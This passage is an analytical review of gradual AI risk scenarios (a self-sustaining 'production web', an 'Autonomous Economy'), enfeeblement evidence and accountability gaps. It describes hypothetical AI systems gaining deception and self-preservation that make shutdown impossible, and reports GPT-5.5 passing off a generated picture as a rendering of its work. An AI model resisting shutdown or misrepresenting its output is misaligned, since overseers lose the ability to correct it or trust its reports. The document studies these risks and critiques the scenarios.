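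In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 had already described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that run without people and gradually come to disregard human values.

### The missing incentive

Critch and Russell reduce their story to four steps:

1. AI spread during a period when it benefited its users.
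2. Institutions gradually handed control to AI, because competition rewarded those that automated their own work and those that dealt with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop had closed, production and consumption gave the companies in it no incentive to protect people, and the companies eventually became harmful.

The first three steps could still lead to a good outcome, since a highly automated economy could make everyone rich. The catastrophe depends on the fourth. Ordinary companies also pollute and exploit people, but business as a whole needs healthy workers to make things and customers with money to buy them. That need limits how badly business can treat people, and the limit disappears in a closed loop.

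Companies with no incentive to protect people would harm them only if they also wanted something people need, such as land or water. Critch and Russell compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes produces toxins that poison swimmers as a side effect. A web that pursued size would probably spread in a similar way. But companies can also have reasons to protect people that come from neither production nor consumption, such as laws, instructions from owners and the values that developers train into the software. These protections must all fail too before harm follows, and step three covers only the failure to slow down.

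### A story with selfish machines

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 Overview tells a similar story, "Autonomous Economy". People first let AI systems draft emails, then give them more tasks with less supervision. Companies automate whole departments because they could not otherwise compete with rivals that have done so, just as a clothing maker with hand looms could not compete with one that had industrial looms. The systems increasingly deal with one another, and business becomes too fast for people to follow, so it makes sense to hand over still more work.

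The two stories differ in what causes the harm. In Hendrycks and colleagues' version, people keep copying the systems that perform best and unwittingly spread deception and self-preservation too. Charming systems become hard to remove, and some people demand rights for AI, so switching it off is no longer an option. People also lose the skills to look after themselves. When the systems begin to act harmfully, regaining control is nearly impossible. In TASRA, the companies can cause harm without these traits. Their goals come from imitating ordinary executives, and the danger is a pattern of trade that leaves people out.

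Tests that caught deceptive models would therefore help prevent "Autonomous Economy" but might not detect a production web. Trade records could reveal a production web, because automated companies would sell more and more of their output to one another. The stories also have different weak points. "Autonomous Economy" depends on the disputed claim that selection makes AI selfish. It does not need a closed loop, because the systems would only have to run something like the power grid, which people would be reluctant to switch off. The production web does not require selfish AI, but it needs an economy that supplies itself with everything.

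### Oil companies and acacia ants

Critch and Russell acknowledge that it may seem strange for a whole industry to threaten the world, and they offer the oil industry as a precedent. People built it, yet it is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. Tobacco companies did the same for years. These cases are good evidence that an industry can resist control without a single mind directing it, but poor evidence that an industry can do without people. Oil companies resist through lobbyists and shareholders, and they pay for it by selling fuel to drivers and power stations. Governments also eventually restricted tobacco, which nobody needs to survive.

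The second precedent is the dependence of some ant species on acacia trees. These ants feed on the trees and lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect them. People who depended on AI for food and power might likewise be unable to get rid of it, even if it began to harm them. But the tree has something like an incentive to feed the ants because they guard it, and people lose the benefit of such an incentive in step four. The ants illustrate how people could become trapped, but not why the web would neglect them.

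Colonies are a closer match for the loop. Many at first depended on a home country and later became independent enough to revolt. However, the colonists had political aims, whereas the companies in TASRA only have to stop depending on people.

### Owners, customers and governments

At the start of the story, people own the companies, buy their products and command the armies. Each role gives people a way to stop a production web, so the story needs an explanation of why none of them works.

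Shareholders would object if their companies stopped paying them. Critics of the 2021 version argued that software that served its owners would warn them that water was running out and spend money to secure it. Software that did not, they said, was misaligned in the usual sense, and solving that problem company by company would prevent the disaster. Critch answered that boards could lose control gradually. At first, a board regularly reviews its automated chief executive's decisions. The reviews slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer, even if the software warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wants the others to keep their reviews, but they never reach an agreement.

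Small delays can matter a lot. Suppose every deal adds 0.1 per cent to a company's value. A company whose board approves one deal a week would grow by 5 per cent in a year, while a rival that lets software close one a day would grow by 44 per cent.

Paying people costs a company much less than waiting for them. Assume that a company grows in proportion to the share of its income that it reinvests, and that it pays a share *s* to people while a rival of equal size reinvests everything. When the rival has grown by a factor of *G*, the more generous company's size relative to the rival is

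Relative size = *G*^(−*s*)

An automated economy that pays out 5 per cent of its output to people would be 63 per cent as large as a rival that pays out nothing, after the rival has grown ten-thousandfold. If it pays out 20 per cent, it would be 16 per cent as large. Five per cent of an output that large would support everybody comfortably. Competition is therefore a good explanation of why people would lose their jobs and their say in decisions, but a weaker one of why they would lose their income. However, people with no say might be unable to collect the payment.

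Companies' need for customers protects people less than it seems to, because companies could buy only from one another if they spent all their income on more mines, factories and robots. They would have to value growth for its own sake, so it matters that the software in TASRA learns to pursue size and market share. A company that existed only to pay its owners would have no reason to spend all its income on expansion.

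Governments are the most serious obstacle. A few large countries have most of the AI and computing industry. Their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less grave than human survival, and they could physically cut off the power. Critics of Critch's story argued that this small group of governments could strike a bargain, much as the nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. Critch replied that each loss of control might be too small to make leaders negotiate. In one version of his story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When some citizens demand a shutdown, their governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

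In 2021 Critch personally estimated the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures that gradually give up control of their technology at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent at most for takeover by a single system. The strongest part of the argument is that a shutdown would be easiest early on, when there is little evidence of harm, and would become harder as the evidence accumulated. The argument is weaker in claiming that powerful governments would keep waiting even after their own survival was clearly at stake.

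### Physical work

A production web can run without people only when none of its essential inputs needs them. If robots did 95 per cent of the necessary work but people still repaired the power lines, the companies in the web would have a reason to keep those people healthy, but not the same reason to look after everyone else.

The physical inputs are far from automated. Robots still struggle in unstructured environments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so building sites, mines and repair work remain difficult for them. Self-driving vehicles, by contrast, have reached mass deployment, so transport is the part of TASRA's web closest to running without people. Uber has warned that robotaxis could reduce work for many drivers over the long run, including those who use driving as a safety net, according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

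### Paid remote work

AI has made faster progress on work that people do at a computer. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, which were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

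When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. The agent had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150 for each project, while the human work cost roughly $580 on average. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best current success rate is probably higher.

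The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and passed off an attractive picture from an image generator as a rendering of it. Catching this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents do badly. Automated companies that bought from one another would need to make such checks reliably, or they would often pay for work they could not use.

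The benchmark also leaves out much of what a company does. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. Managers decide which projects are worth commissioning, and theirs is the first job that software takes over in TASRA.

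### Freelance hiring

Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the fields most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, ratings and job history together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful.

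Beginners have lost the most. Entry-level projects fell from almost 15 per cent of Upwork's projects in 2024 to under 9 per cent in 2025, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The number of entry-level projects fell by another 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Beginners could still have lost work, since larger projects tend to go to experienced people, and OpenAI has an interest in emphasising encouraging findings.

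The change has been slower than in TASRA's scenario, where software and robots can do almost any job within a few years. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, demand in the most exposed fields on Upwork was down by only about 7 per cent. The market-wide drop of 19.1 per cent in the first half of 2026 suggests a faster decline, but the two figures come from different counts. Neither covers salaried work, where employers have to cut jobs by dismissing people or not replacing those who leave.

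### AI research

Automating AI research could change that pace, because better AI would speed up automation elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, equivalent to a million human researchers. They expect such a workforce to make decades of progress in a few months. However, the calculation leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need.

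The gain also depends on how much of the work still needs people. If AI did a tenth of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 11 per cent faster. If AI did nine tenths of it instantly, the work would go ten times as fast. The real gain at the early stage could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people steer.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Software also upgrades other software in TASRA's story, but at Google DeepMind AI systems assist the scientists who design, train and debug new models.

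## Enfeeblement and the loss of human skill

People eventually forget how to do jobs they no longer need to do. Enfeeblement is the loss of know-how until people can no longer govern themselves, and it could happen even if automated companies treated people well. A production web of such companies might feed and house everybody and still leave nobody able to run a farm or a power station without it.

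### Lotus eaters and the slide into dependence

Hendrycks and Mazeika define enfeeblement in one sentence of their 2022 guide and describe in an appendix how it might come about. In this scenario, organisations hand control to AI to keep up, and people become economically irrelevant. Once AI has automated parts of many industries, displaced workers may struggle to re-enter them, and they have little reason to gain knowledge or skills.

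The 2023 Overview keeps most of this but puts more weight on convenience. Hendrycks and colleagues expect "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup by machines. As problems become faster and more complex, people hand over nearly all intellectual work to AI, and later physical work, and they lose their understanding of how civilisation works. Eventually the only practical way to handle problems that AI has helped to complicate may be to use more AI. This feedback is the Overview's main addition, and it makes the loss of skill hard to reverse. In the story "Autonomous Economy", people also spend less time with one another because AI companions offer company without asking for compromise. They become worse at cooperating, which they would need to do to regain control.

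The Overview cites *Human Compatible* for the term "enfeeblement". The 2019 book is by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later wrote TASRA with Critch. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching what they need to keep civilisation going, or roughly ten years for each of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived. Every generation has had to repeat the effort because civilisation would otherwise fall apart. If machines can keep it going, that reason disappears, and Russell fears that the habit of learning could decay quickly.

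*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a future "race of lotus eaters", after the people in Greek myth who eat a plant that makes them forget their homes. Russell compares it to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to lectures. The scenario assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of building machines that serve human preferences. Such machines might agree that people should stay vigorous, and volunteer to stand back. But effort is tiring, so people may choose to build systems that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be".

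Russell treats enfeeblement as a kind of misuse, whereas the Overview treats it as a result of racing. The difference matters for remedies. A common rule could relieve the pressure on companies that automate only because their rivals do. But if people give up effort because they dislike it, a rule would have to stop them from getting something they want. Russell's version is also harder to dismiss as misalignment under another name, because the machines in it work as intended.

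### Four claims in one

Both the guide and the Overview combine four claims that need different evidence:

- Individuals lose skills they once had, or never acquire them.
- Institutions lose expertise, so that a hospital or ministry no longer employs anyone who can do a job or judge whether a machine has done it well.
- People lose the incentive to learn.
- Society can no longer take functions back from machines.

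Any of these claims can be true without the others. Drivers who follow a navigation app may forget the streets while the city's planners still know them. A society could be unable to switch off a system that its engineers fully understand, because it could not survive the weeks without power that would follow. The argument that enfeeblement is an existential risk depends on the fourth claim, the only one that describes something permanent, but most of the evidence concerns the first.

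### Calculators, autopilots and factories

Calculators are the mildest precedent. In 1986, the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons kept their paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to harm those skills. Schools kept teaching and testing arithmetic, so pupils still had a reason to learn it and teachers kept their expertise. An adult who has forgotten long division can relearn it in an afternoon. The calculator precedent therefore supports a weak version of the first claim and does not support the others.

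In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the manual flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An emergency can expose these weaknesses. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found several causes, so the crash can't be attributed to lost skill alone.

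Airlines and regulators kept pilots' manual flying skills from disappearing. Pilots still have an incentive to stay competent because the law requires them to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying. In 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. Experience with autopilots is good evidence that skills weaken when machines take over routine work, and also that institutions can maintain those skills if someone pays for the practice.

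Manufacturing provides better evidence about institutions. When a country's factories close, it loses suppliers, apprenticeships and experienced teams as well as individual workers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build a factory in Arizona and start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory now makes advanced chips, with the help of $6.6 billion in US government grants. Bringing this work back was slow and expensive, but it succeeded because people elsewhere still knew how to do it.

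In the 2000s the United States wanted to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. Congressional auditors reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, but only after learning that the original had depended on an impurity. The first makers had not known the impurity was important, so better records would not have solved that problem.

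Both manufacturing cases ended in recovery, which counts against the claim that lost functions are gone for good. But the people recovering them could rely on working power stations, universities and supply chains, and the knowledge they needed was still held by others or had been until recently. If AI took over a function worldwide, there might be no foreign technicians to bring in. On the other hand, an AI system that could do the work might also be able to teach it.

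### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 the centres began using AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. For a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

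Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies, or 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The lead researcher, Marcin Romańczyk, called the result a surprise and attributed it partly to overreliance, according to Fortune (2025).

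The study's design cannot show that AI was the cause. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a difference between two periods can also reflect seasonal changes or changes in which patients doctors refer. The review searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study.

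The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the later unassisted group. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

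A decline within three months more plausibly reflects a change of habit than the loss of a skill practised for decades. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen while the software was on, and someone used to waiting for a marker may search less actively without it. If so, the doctors might recover as quickly as they declined, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, although these were rare enough that a modest change would have been hard to see.

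A prospective trial sets up the comparison in advance, which removes some of these problems. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* presents such a trial, which included doctors with different levels of experience and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, since one study suggested a fall in unassisted detection and a prospective trial found neither improvement nor decline.

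Even if the Polish result is right, patients may still benefit from the AI. A summary of 20 randomised trials, cited in the Polish paper, found that the software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points while it is on. If that gain is added to the original 28.4 per cent, a hospital whose unassisted rate has fallen to 22.4 per cent still finds more adenomas overall than before, as long as it uses the software in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may already have weakened the unassisted doctors in such trials. If the 8 points should be added to 22.4 per cent instead, the break-even point rises to about 74 per cent of examinations. In both cases, it is sensible for a single hospital to leave the software on all the time. Doing so improves care but deepens dependence, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues think enfeeblement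 happens.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

Unlike experienced doctors, students who rely on AI may never gain the skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). During maths practice, some pupils used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, some used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version had no measurable effect on exam scores.

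Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored much higher than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered one library and a single session, so it cannot show whether the gap would close after a month on the job.

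Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). An average pupil would move from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most.
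- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor brought small gains, similar to those without one. Pupils seldom used the tutor, Oreopoulos and Low report in *One Click Away* (August 2026).
- At a US university, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, October 2026). Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

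The trials differ in the students' ages, the software and the outcome measured, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. Supervision is one explanation that fits the Turkish experiment. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, while the university students could decide for themselves how to use the software. A student who wants to finish an assignment quickly has a reason to ask for the answer, and the harm appears only later. Russell makes the same argument about tiring effort on a larger scale.

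The Sierra Leone result shows that AI can build human skill quickly where teaching is scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that delegating to machines always weakens people. Enfeeblement may instead depend on how people use AI and who decides how they use it. The Tennessee result is less encouraging, since a helpful tutor does nothing for pupils who do not open it. Of these trials, it also comes closest to testing the claim about incentives, although the pupils still had grades to earn.

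There is little direct evidence that people lose the will to learn. Some think curiosity would keep people learning even without economic reasons. Chess supports this view, since millions of people still study the game although computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. But chess players compete against one another, so their skill is still rewarded. Russell replies that curiosity depends on culture. Scientific curiosity developed over thousands of years in societies that rewarded learning because they needed it. Experiments lasting weeks or months cannot settle the question, because every participant grew up in a society that still needs educated people.

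### Expertise inside institutions

If enough learners fail to acquire a skill, institutions lose it too, but after a long delay. Suppose a health service employs 1,000 specialists whose ages are spread evenly over 40-year careers. Each year 25 retire and 25 newly trained specialists replace them. If AI lets the service train half as many, the number falls by 12 or 13 a year. After ten years 875 specialists remain, and few managers would see a crisis. After forty years only 500 remain, all of whom learned the job with AI at hand. The cut in training would be easiest to reverse in the first year, when its effect is hardest to notice.

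Hospitals are already discussing the loss of skill. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at a conference which skills clinicians need to keep, noting that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). In a US survey, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The survey did not measure skill, but it shows that the people affected have noticed the danger, which makes medicine a poor match for the Overview's picture of a society that drifts into enfeeblement without realising it.

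Medicine also has advantages that other fields lack, because licensing bodies can require training even if hospitals don't want to pay for it, and patients' deaths are recorded. Freelance design and programming have no licences or regulators. The sharp fall in beginners' projects on Upwork is therefore more worrying for institutional expertise than the modest fall in overall demand, because today's beginners would be the experts of the 2040s. It is too early to tell whether they are learning elsewhere.

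### Accepting the machine's judgement

People can depend on a machine without losing any skill, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

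The radiologists deferred to the machine even though they had not forgotten how to read a mammogram during the experiment. This undermines the common reassurance that a person will check what the machine does, even before any deskilling has taken place. Deference and deskilling probably make each other worse, since the least experienced radiologists deferred most, and a profession that trained fewer people on unaided cases would have more members like them.

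Surveys outside medicine have similar findings. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people in office and professional jobs about 936 times they had used AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more. The data are self-reported, and the correlation does not show that trusting the AI caused people to think less. An easy task, for example, may lead someone to trust the AI and also require little critical thought.

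An experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which Zhou also mentions, measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the least engagement, as one would expect of people getting help, and this is not alarming by itself. In a more important later test, the researchers took ChatGPT away from some people who had used it and gave it to some who had not. Only 18 people took part in this test, too few to establish a lasting effect.

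The largest study of real conversations concerns judgement more than skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that summarises them without showing researchers the users' words. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. They mostly rated the potential for these outcomes, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next.

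Severe potential was rare. The most common severe form, in which a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including the emojis and the hour to send them, and returned for the next instruction without learning to write their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in a smaller number of cases. Some users had sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

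In conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI with more personal questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. This is good evidence for Russell's suspicion that people will prefer a system that helps a little too much, and a reason to doubt that users' choices will correct the problem. Developers train assistants partly on such ratings, so they could end up rewarding the behaviour without meaning to.

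The study does not directly show enfeeblement. Sharma and colleagues measured outcomes rather than abilities, and a person who sends a message that AI wrote may be perfectly able to write one. They also looked at single conversations, while dependence builds up over many. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, whose product they studied, although the findings are unflattering to it. The researchers connect their work to the larger thesis by conjecturing that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the human members have stopped making their own judgments, more and more of the economy and culture would reflect values that nobody holds.

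### Ordinary change or enfeeblement

People have always given up skills when tools replaced them, and few regret it. Tanner reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, told the conference he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of the complications. He concluded that people are smart enough to find solutions if they remember to work towards them.

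Chehade's example answers the first claim well, since a surgeon who has lost one technique and gained a better one is not enfeebled. It is weaker against the other claims. Surgeons used the new instruments as well as the old, so their expertise moved to a different technique but stayed within the profession. The Overview predicts that people will have nothing left to move up to, because AI would take over the new tasks as well. Chehade's example also depends on the new technology covering its own failures. That worked for surgery, but it is the same reliance on more technology that Hendrycks and colleagues consider a trap.

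Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, work out what they value, or act on it. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation is therefore deskilling but not disempowerment. By the same standard, forgetting long division is harmless, while losing the ability to tell a sound argument from a fluent one is not. Many skills fall in between. A finance minister does not need to calculate a budget by hand but does need to recognise an absurd forecast, and people usually learn to do that by making forecasts.

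A second test, which applies to whole societies, is whether people can relearn a lost function in less time than they can manage without it. The United States needed more than four years to start making advanced chips in Arizona, and could wait because it went on buying them from abroad. A city without electricity is in serious trouble within days. If training engineers to run the grid without AI took five years, the city could not realistically recover, even if nobody had become less intelligent. Societies can prepare by keeping some people trained and some equipment that works without AI, as airlines keep pilots in practice. This costs money every year and brings no return until something fails, so companies under competitive pressure have a reason to drop it.

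No study has measured whether people are losing the capacity for self-government, and the existing experiments could not, because they cover single tasks, such as finding adenomas or learning a software library, over periods from an hour to a few months. Self-government needs many people who can recognise that something has gone wrong, agree on what to do and make institutions do it. This capacity can survive a decline in individual skill. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas, but their hospitals had kept records, researchers compared the results with the AI switched off, and other doctors debated what the comparison meant. A health ministry could still order more unassisted practice. Enfeeblement in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense would begin when nobody ran such comparisons any more, or when only the AI could judge the results.

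## Diffuse responsibility and accountability gaps

Diffusion of responsibility, the first type of risk in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, covers harms that no person or body is responsible for preventing. A health ministry, by contrast, is responsible for hospitals and can order doctors to practise without AI. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred but nobody can make any person or body answer for it, in law or in practice. Either can occur without the other. If ten factories together poison a river, all of them may still have to pay. A single company may also cause harm by itself and pay nothing, even though everybody knows it was responsible.

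### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. US regulators described the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period those traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

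The crash required both the fund's program and the traders' programs, and each did roughly what its owner had built it to do. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a possible culprit, Navinder Sarao, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel in order to move prices. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Even if he contributed a lot, his orders moved prices only because other companies' programs reacted to them, so the crash still fits Critch and Russell's first type.

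After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and by June regulators had begun to introduce automatic pauses for individual shares, almost five years before prosecutors charged Sarao. People can therefore fix a diffuse problem without first agreeing on whose fault it was. But they needed a regulator with authority over the whole market, and Critch and Russell see no equivalent for algorithms in general. They also warn that people may be unable to reverse the damage once AI is more powerful and widespread.

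### A prediction that comes true

Critch and Russell's story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" unfolds more slowly. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about anyone from data that is public or for sale, such as social media posts and shopping records. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle because the information is publicly available. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests spreads on social media, the algorithm learns from it, and those people become even less likely to be hired.

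Made-up numbers show how little it takes to start the cycle. Suppose police arrest 4 per cent of a group's employed members and 10 per cent of its unemployed members each year, and employers reject applicants from any group whose overall arrest rate is above 5 per cent. With unemployment at 10 per cent, the group's rate is 4.6 per cent and its members get jobs. A recession that raises unemployment to 20 per cent pushes the rate to 5.2 per cent. Employers stop hiring from the group, unemployment climbs to 60 per cent, and the rate reaches 7.6 per cent. When the recession ends, the group is still above the limit. The algorithm's figures are right the whole time. But if an employer hired an unemployed member of the group, that person's risk of arrest would fall to 4 per cent, which is below the limit.

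None of the parties could end this alone. The scientists cannot recall a free algorithm, and an employer that stopped using it would help only its own applicants. A single group of scientists created the algorithm, so the story counts as diffusion only because so many people use it.

### Wilful indifference

In wilful indifference, Critch and Russell's fourth type of risk, the makers expect harm and carry on anyway. In their story "Harmful A/B Testing", a company called X-corp uses software that tests variations of its product and keeps the ones that attract more users. The software finds that the user base grows when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that there are too few checks that the product benefits its users, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One employee gets an outside non-profit to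 audit the company. The testing system is too opaque for the auditors to reach a conclusion, no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company goes on growing.

When responsibility is diffuse, there may be nobody to warn. In the X-corp story, the warning reaches people who could act on it but have a financial reason not to. Critch and Russell think reform in such a company is difficult without some chance of exposure or intervention from outside, and in the story opacity removes that chance. Opacity also makes wilful indifference look like an honest mistake, which gives a company a reason not to study its own product too closely. Courts in some countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

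### Four different gaps

The phrase "accountability gap" covers at least four problems:

- Nobody caused the harm alone, as in the flash crash. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.
- Nobody could have foreseen the harm, because the system behaved in a way that its makers had not planned.
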